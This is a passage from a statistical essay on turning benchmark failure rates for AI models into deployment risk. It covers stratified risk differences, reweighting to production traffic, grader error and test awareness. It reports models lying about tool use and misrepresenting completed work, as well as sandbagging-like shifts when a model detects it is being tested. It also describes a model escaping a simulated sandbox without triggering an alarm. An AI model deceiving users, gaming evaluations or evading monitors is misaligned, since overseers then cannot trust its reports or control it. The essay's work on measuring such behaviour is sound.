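Σwₖ²[p₁ₖ(1 − p₁ₖ)/n₁ₖ + p₀ₖ(1 − p₀ₖ)/n₀ₖ] / (Σwₖ)²,

where p₁ₖ and p₀ₖ are the true rates. Greenland and Robins inserted the observed rates. That works in large strata but underestimates the variance in small ones, by half with two tests per arm. Qiu and colleagues correct this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n where the observed rates enter. If the target is the average effect in a population, they add a second term for chance in the strata's sizes and in the split between arms. With a constant effect, that chance matters little, since every stratum would give the same answer.

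The default variance formula in SAS, published by Sato in 1989, assumes that the risk difference is the same in every stratum. In simulations where the effect varied strongly between strata, its nominal 95% intervals contained the weighted average of the strata's differences about 97.5% of the time, which reduces power. In some settings, they contained the population average only about 93% of the time. The R package in *The RobinCar Family* (2026) provides the version with the extra term.

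An evaluator who wants the average over a benchmark's own prompts can treat the stratum sizes as fixed and omit the extra term. The extra term is necessary if the prompts are a random sample from a larger population and the evaluator wants the average over that population. Neither formula works when each question is a stratum and each model answers it once, because every observed rate is then 0 or 1 and the estimated variance is zero. The paired standard error from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is appropriate in that case.

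*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* compared ten methods in simulated trials with 30 to 150 participants, divided into strata by two yes-or-no covariates. The comparison covered 45 settings, with 50,000 simulated trials in each. When the treatment had no effect, tests based on the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference gave too many false positives in small trials, whether they used Sato's variance or Qiu and colleagues'. Their false positive rate approached the intended 5% at around 120 participants. The Mantel–Haenszel test's rate stayed close to 5% at every trial size.

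This qualifies the advice of Qiu and colleagues to use the risk difference and its new variance for both the test and the interval. They are right that a p-value and an interval can contradict each other when they concern different quantities. With several hundred prompts, the false-positive problem should be minor. In a pilot with 60, the Mantel–Haenszel test is safer, and the interval around the risk difference is likely to be somewhat too narrow.

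### What the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is about

Textbooks usually present the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of whether a common odds ratio equals 1. A short derivation shows why Glimm can read it as a test of an average risk difference instead. In a stratum with a events in the first arm and c in the second, the excess over the expected count is

a − n₁(a + c)/n = (n₀a − n₁c)/n = (n₁n₀/n)(a/n₁ − c/n₀).

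This is the Mantel–Haenszel weight times the stratum's risk difference. Now suppose the first arm has the same share q of the tests in every stratum. Then n₁ = qn and n₀ = (1 − q)n, so the weight is q(1 − q)n. Summed over the strata, the excess is

q(1 − q)Σnₖdₖ = q(1 − q)ND,

where N is the total number of tests and D = Σ(nₖ/N)dₖ is the average risk difference, weighted by stratum size. The numerator of the test statistic is the square of this sum, so apart from a constant it is D².

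In the radiology data, q(1 − q) is 1/4, N is 1,092 and D is −36/546, which gives an excess of −18. The agents with both safeguards had 69 episodes with errors, 18 fewer than the 87 expected. In the fine-tuning data, one arm had a third of the answers, so q(1 − q) is 2/9, and the excess of 18.33 is 2/9 × 2,880 × 0.0286.

Two models that answer the same prompts the same number of times always meet the condition, with q = 1/2. The test then assesses whether their failure rates differ on average over the benchmark's mix of prompts. In the invented task sets from the biology discussion, access to models raised success by 60 points on set A and lowered it by 20 points on set B. With 100 prompts per arm in A and 300 in B, the average difference is (100 × 60 − 300 × 20)/400 = 0. The test statistic is therefore exactly 0 and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, even though both effects are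 large. Testing the average difference over a different mix of prompts would require different weights.

McNemar's test follows the same pattern. In the example with 1,000 questions, its numerator is (30 − 15)², and the difference of 15 is the accuracy gap of 1.5 percentage points times 1,000. The p-value of 0.025 therefore applies to the 1.5-point gap as much as to the odds ratio of 2.

When effects vary across strata but average to zero, Glimm's result that the test is valid holds if the arms are equal. The test's variance formula assumes no effect in any stratum. With equal arms, it therefore overstates the variance within strata, but by exactly the amount that random stratum sizes add. Qiu and colleagues' warning that the test does not control false positives when effects average to zero applies only to unequal arms. In one example, four equally common strata each have a rate of 30% in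 the control arm, and their rates in the treatment arm are 55%, 5%, 55% and 5%. A nominal 5% test gives false positives 5% of the time with equal arms, but 8.7% when the treatment arm has 90% of the participants and 2.5% when it has 10%.

When a benchmark's mix of prompts is fixed, the stratum sizes add no variation, so the formula overstates the variance even with equal arms. With the same four strata, the false-positive rate would be about 4.1%, making the test slightly conservative. This is a minor drawback, given that the test doesn't require assuming a common odds ratio.

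### Chatbots and cancer treatment

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, reported odds ratios first. They tested whether 14 language models give worse answers when a user's question contains a belief that contradicts the medical evidence. The conversations covered 15 standard treatments, such as chemotherapy, and 15 unproven ones, such as colloidal silver. In "misaligned" conversations the user promoted an unproven treatment or doubted a standard one, and in "aligned" conversations the user did the reverse. The user asked five questions, either within one conversation or as separate prompts. GPT-5-mini then rated the five answers together.

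The answers were unsafe in 93 of 644 misaligned conversations (14.4%) and 32 of 628 aligned ones (5.1%), an odds ratio of 3.14 (2.07 to 4.78). A GEE clustered by language model and adjusted for format gave an odds ratio of 3.04 (1.32 to 7.01). The GEE interval is twice as wide on the log scale, and may still be too narrow because there are only 14 clusters. Kouzy and colleagues correctly describe the unsafe rate as nearly tripling; the risk ratio is 2.8.

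| Format | Aligned | Misaligned | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 25 of 305 (8.2%) | 66 of 312 (21.2%) | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| One conversation | 7 of 323 (2.2%) | 27 of 332 (8.1%) | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The arms are slightly unequal because the researchers excluded 408 planned conversations with failed or cut-off responses. The Mantel–Haenszel weights are 154 for separate prompts and 164 for single conversations. The pooled risk difference is 9.4 points, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 12.5 if conversations are treated as independent.

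Kouzy and colleagues report that asking everything in one conversation lowered the unsafe rate by about 13 percentage points for misaligned questions and 6 for aligned ones. The interaction was not significant on the odds-ratio scale (p = 0.57), which they name in the figure caption but not in the main text. On the risk-difference scale, the same counts give an interaction of 7.0 points (0.6 to 13.4, p = 0.03), again treating conversations as independent. The data are compatible with one odds ratio for both kinds of question but fit a single risk difference poorly.

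The type of treatment matters more. For unproven treatments, the unsafe rate was 15.4% when the user promoted them and 1.6% when the user questioned them, an odds ratio of 11.5. For standard treatments, it was 13.4% when the user doubted them and 8.7% when the user supported them, an odds ratio of 1.6. The odds ratios are unlikely to differ this much by chance (p = 0.0003, again assuming independence), so the two types do not share a common odds ratio of 3.14. The average difference of about 9 points still correctly describes a test set with equal numbers of both types, but it too combines different effects, 13.9 points for unproven treatments and 4.7 for standard ones.

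The radiology abstract reports the error rate under each configuration and the differences in percentage points, so a hospital can see that about 13% of the simulated episodes still ended in a high-severity error with both safeguards. The cancer abstract reports both rates and the odds ratio for the user's framing, but it gives a difference in percentage points only for the conversation format. Readers have to subtract 5.1 from 14.4 themselves to learn that misaligned questions added about nine unsafe conversations per hundred.

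## From subgroup rates to a deployment risk

The error rate of about 13% for the safeguarded radiology agents applies to scenarios that researchers wrote, and a hospital's workload would be different. Deployment risk is the probability of a bad outcome per use, given the mix of uses a model meets in service. If sₖ is the share of uses in stratum k and rₖ is the model's failure rate there, the deployment risk is

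R = Σsₖrₖ.

This is direct standardization, with the service's own traffic as the standard population.

### Two routes to the rates

An evaluator can measure each rₖ directly by testing the model in every stratum. The alternative is to take the old model's rate p in each stratum and convert it with a common odds ratio ψ. The new model's rate is then

ψp/(1 − p + ψp),

the same conversion that Doi and colleagues recommend for individual patients. This route is convenient when the old model is already in service, because its logs supply p and a benchmark has to supply only ψ. But ψ must then hold in every stratum, including those where failures are too rare to check it.

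In this invented example, the new model has twice the old model's odds of failure on each kind of request.

| Requests | Share of traffic | Share of benchmark | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 98% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Health | 1.9% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Hazardous | 0.1% | 40% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Average over the benchmark | | | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Average over traffic | | | 0.16% | 0.30% |

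Both models fail about 50 times as often on the benchmark as in traffic. Hazardous requests cause 91% of the old model's failures on the benchmark but only 13% in traffic, where everyday requests cause 63%.

The common odds ratio is 2 in both settings. The marginal odds ratios, 1.82 on the benchmark and 1.95 in traffic, are below 2 because of non-collapsibility. The added risk differs far more, at 61 failures per thousand requests on the benchmark and 1.5 per thousand in traffic.

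Reweighting cannot change which model ranks higher here, because the new one is worse on every kind of request. It can change the order if each model does better on some kinds of request, or if the score itself depends on how common the target cases are. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests how well language models spot money laundering on a subset of transactions with extra illicit cases, then weights the results to match the full data, in which 0.12% of transactions are illicit. In the subset, 32.8% of the transactions that GPT-OSS-20B flagged were illicit. After weighting, the figure was 0.118%, slightly worse than flagging at random. The top model by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, changed from Qwen3.5-397B to the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B. Even that model barely beat a rule that flags every transaction.

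### Averaging a regression's predictions

A regression is useful when there are many strata or a covariate is continuous, such as the length of a conversation. The calculation is the one used to get a marginal odds ratio from an adjusted analysis. As *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials* describes it, the analyst fits the regression, predicts the probability of the outcome for every case under each arm, and averages the predictions for each arm.

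With equal weights, this gives the average over the benchmark, 8.8% and 14.9% in the example. For another population, each case i needs its own weight wᵢ, and the risk in arm j is

Σwᵢ Pr(Y = 1 | arm j, zᵢ),

where zᵢ stands for the covariates of case i, as in *Using marginal standardisation to estimate relative risk without dichotomising continuous outcomes*. If the benchmark has 1,000 prompts, each of its 200 everyday prompts gets a weight of 0.98/200 and each of its 400 hazardous prompts gets 0.001/400. An everyday prompt then counts almost 2,000 times as much as a hazardous one.

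Records without outcomes can also represent the target population. *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression* uses them for a thyroid disorder. It fits a regression on age and sex, adds 52 dummy records to the data, one for each combination of age and sex, and weights the predictions for these records by national population counts. An evaluator could likewise add one record for each kind of request and weight its prediction by usage.

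The regression can follow either route to the rates, depending on whether it includes interactions between arm and stratum.

*Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* points out that the averaging has to use probabilities, not odds ratios. Two shortcuts break this rule. The first predicts the outcome for a single case with average covariates, which *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* calls the conditional method. In the example, it puts the old model's traffic risk at 0.11% instead of 0.16%, and its benchmark rate at 3.0% instead of 8.8%. The second applies the common odds ratio to the overall baseline. As with the invented easy and hard tasks, this gives the wrong answer, putting the new model's benchmark rate at 16.2% instead of 14.9%. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* calls this substitution method "often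 biased". In traffic the error is small, 0.31% instead of 0.30%, because failures are rare.

### When the largest stratum shows no failures

A benchmark that concentrates on hazardous requests gives a poor estimate of the traffic risk, even with the right weights. The old model's true traffic risk is 0.16%. Its failure rate on everyday prompts is 0.1%, so it has an 82% chance of passing all 200 in the benchmark. If the other two rates are exactly right, the estimated traffic risk is then 0.06%. One everyday failure would raise the estimate to 0.55%, and more failures would raise it further.

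Switching to the common odds ratio doesn't help, because an observed baseline of zero stays at zero whatever ψ is. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Zero failures in 200 prompts are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. Because everyday requests make up 98% of traffic, the overall risk could also be about 1.5%, which is ten times the true figure.

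Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 different everyday prompts without a failure. At that limit, a service that handles a million such prompts a day could still fail on up to 1,000 of them.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the rule in reverse. With 100,000 sampled conversations, there is a 95% chance of seeing a misbehavior at least once if its true rate is about 0.003%.

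Firth's penalty keeps odds ratios finite when a count is zero, but it can distort an estimate of deployment risk. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* shows that it pulls the average predicted probability away from the observed rate and toward 50%. When each stratum has its own rate, the penalty adds half a failure and half a success to each. Zero failures in 200 everyday prompts then gives an estimated rate of 0.25%, and the estimated traffic risk is 0.30%, about twice the true risk. The new model's true risk is also 0.30%, so the penalty alone could hide the whole difference between the models or create a false one of the same size.

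### Rates from production traffic

If an evaluator samples requests uniformly from real traffic, each kind of request appears in proportion to its share. The plain failure rate then estimates R, so the evaluator doesn't need to define strata or look up usage shares.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, it grades real conversations in the same way so the researchers can check their forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

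| Misbehavior by GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21.

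To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This guaranteed the right mix of requests, but the largest errors remained. They came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as tools that behave differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was about as good as the simulation. It was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories, and the preregistered test showed no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the important categories, but nobody knows which they are until after the release. The researchers also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the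 release, though before they looked at the outcomes.

The results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

Some failures are still too rare to measure. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Ruling out unknown kinds of failure is even harder. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues set theirs at 2.9 because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new misbehavior only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. For rare failures,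 they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the selection, which again requires stratum weights.

### Does a benchmark's odds ratio hold in traffic?

Evaluators outside large AI companies usually have to reweight benchmark results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does so by multiplying the benchmark failure rate for each kind of request by how often users send it. Models refused sexual content and violent or extremist content at similar rates on the benchmark, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times as high.

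This calculation is right only if benchmark prompts resemble real ones within each stratum. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this assumption as a covariate-shift model, in which the mix of prompts differs between testing and deployment but the distribution of outcomes for a given type of prompt stays the same.

OpenAI's data allow a rough check. The company also tests its models on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on these prompts and in traffic, with odds ratios calculated from the published rates.

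| Category | Challenging prompts, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Odds ratio | Traffic per 100,000 answers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% and 21.0% | 1.1 | 56.0 and 63.4 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 2.1% and 5.7% | 2.8 | 17.8 and 39.0 | 2.2 |
| Violence | 9.1% and 16.9% | 2.0 | 11.4 and 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% and 6.7% | 1.8 | 88.7 and 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% and 3.4% | 3.9 | 7.2 and 12.3 | 1.7 |
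| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% and 2.9% | 1.4 | 24.9 and 15.9 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% and 1.3% | 0.27 | 5.0 and 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% and 0.0% | 0 | 13.2 and 11.4 | 0.86 |

Subgroup failure rates on a test don't carry over to deployment. GPT-5.4's failure rate for violence was 1,200 times as high on the test's challenging prompts as in traffic, and its rate for sexual content was about 60 times as high. The most common failure was harassment on the test and sexual content in traffic.

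The test's odds ratios match those in traffic somewhat better, with the same direction in seven of the eight categories, but not well enough for a forecast. Multiplying GPT-5.2's traffic odds by the test's odds ratio would have predicted GPT-5.4's rate almost perfectly for harassment and fairly well for hate. In the other six categories, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Extremism is missing from the table because neither model failed on any challenging prompt in that category, yet the category's failure rate in traffic rose more than fivefold. One release earlier, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on challenging prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in traffic.

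Some of this mismatch is noise. For example, GPT-5.2's self-harm rate is based on about ten failures. The users also changed between the two periods, so the traffic odds ratios do not isolate the effect of the model. OpenAI also chose the challenging prompts because earlier models had failed on them, which makes them an unusually severe test of whether evaluation results resemble traffic results.

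Ordinary benchmark prompts can also be unrepresentative in ways that a topic label doesn't capture. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. The probability of a harmful answer sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. The failure rate of a stratum called "hazardous requests" can therefore depend heavily on how its prompts are worded. The best protection is to draw the prompts in each stratum at random from real use.

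Public chat logs can partly substitute for recent production traffic. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a data set that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent OpenAI traffic. WildChat's errors were largest where usage has changed most. For six misbehaviors typical of agents, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

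### Uncertain shares, imperfect graders and unequal harms

Usage shares are rarely known exactly, and small strata can greatly affect the estimated risk. If hazardous requests made up 1% of the invented traffic instead of 0.1%, with the share of everyday requests reduced to match, the old model's risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.34% and the new model's from 0.30% to 0.60%. The shares also change over time. In OpenAI's data, misbehavior rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between successive models, although part of the weekly variation came from updates to the system's instructions. A more capable model may also attract new uses that don't appear in the old logs.

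Grading errors matter much more in deployment traffic than on a benchmark. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. If the true failure rate is R, the measured rate is 0.9R + 0.001(1 − R).

| | Old model, true rate | Old model, measured | New model, true rate | New model, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 8.8% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Traffic | 0.16% | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

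The false alarms barely affect the results on the benchmark, but in traffic they make up about 40% of the old model's apparent failures and reduce the odds ratio from 1.95 to 1.55. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for R, but measuring a false-alarm rate near 0.1% takes thousands of hand-checked good answers.

The grader's error rates may also differ between models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new model can write in a style that the grader misjudges, even on identical prompts. It recommends checking a sample of each model's answers with a more reliable method. If the grader's average error for a model is not zero, the evaluator should recalibrate the grader or report no rate for that model.

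Graders that look for deception depend on the model's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. A falling rate of detected deception could therefore mean that graders are detecting a smaller share of it.

The sum Σsₖrₖ also counts every failure equally. Weighting each stratum by a severity hₖ gives the expected harm, Σsₖrₖhₖ. If a health failure is 10 times as bad as an everyday failure, and a hazardous failure is 100 times as bad as an everyday one, hazardous requests account for 13% of the old model's failures in traffic but 81% of its expected harm. With these weights, the new model has 1.7 times the expected harm of the old one and 1.9 times as many failures. The severity weights are value judgments, so readers who disagree with them need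 each stratum's failure rate to apply their own.

### Behavior under test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in deployment as it does under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on these findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

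A model can suspect a test without acting differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction about Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that test awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts, but according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behavior changed or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a failure rate for test awareness.

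*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change directly in a small experiment that added a line to a task that invites cheating, identifying the environment as part of a benchmark.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 took a shortcut | Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 2.6 |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 15 |

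The added line barely affected the older model's behavior but greatly improved the newer one's, so it also inflated the odds ratio between them. Test awareness can therefore distort a comparison between models as well as a single model's rate. The experiment covers only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it would be in deployment. In another of the institute's tests, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm. 凤凰网 reports that the tested version had its safeguards switched off, and that the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. When those runs are included, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

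Replaying real conversations reduces the problem. In a test by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Models that are better at spotting tests may still find differences, particularly when the simulation has to imitate tools. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a language model shown a real and a simulated transcript at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

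### One figure or a table of subgroups

A single risk figure helps with decisions. When a developer is choosing between two versions, each better on some requests, the weighted sum gives an explicit rule for trading them off. A company or regulator can also set a threshold in advance, such as one failure per thousand requests, and check after release whether the model meets it. Without an agreed figure, a developer with 20 subgroup results can emphasize the flattering ones.

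The weights should then be public and open to challenge. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four tests with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, calls the result illustrative, and reports how it changes with other weights.

The main reason to use subgroup rates is that a small population can bear most of the harm. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a person in a mental health crisis. The old model fails in 5% of these and in 0.01% of all others, for an overall risk of 0.060%. People in crisis suffer 83% of the failures. A new model fails in 5.5% of the crisis conversations and 0.001% of the others. The overall risk falls to 0.056%, so the new model would pass a test based only on overall risk, even though it is more dangerous to the people most at risk.

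A rate measured across all production traffic can also hide a much higher rate in a small subgroup. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 answers, but that total includes answers about recipes and homework. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in a thousand went to someone with such beliefs. The model would then have reinforced them in about 5% of those answers.

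Evaluators sometimes report only the worst subgroup's rate, but the highest of many noisy rates is usually higher than that subgroup's true rate. With 20 subgroups, 200 prompts in each and a true failure rate of 1% everywhere, there is a 65% chance that at least one subgroup shows a rate of 2.5% or more. It is safer to name the vulnerable groups in advance and test each with enough prompts to give a narrow interval.

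*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing scores weighted for a few typical environments, along with the spread across tasks and a separate test for rare, serious failures. This seems better than choosing between one figure and many, particularly if the developer also publishes each subgroup's share and rate, so that users with a different mix of requests can calculate their own risk. In a clinic where 70% of requests concern health, 29.9% are everyday and 0.1% are hazardous, the hypothetical models above would fail on 1.4% and 2.8% of requests, about nine times as often as in general traffic.
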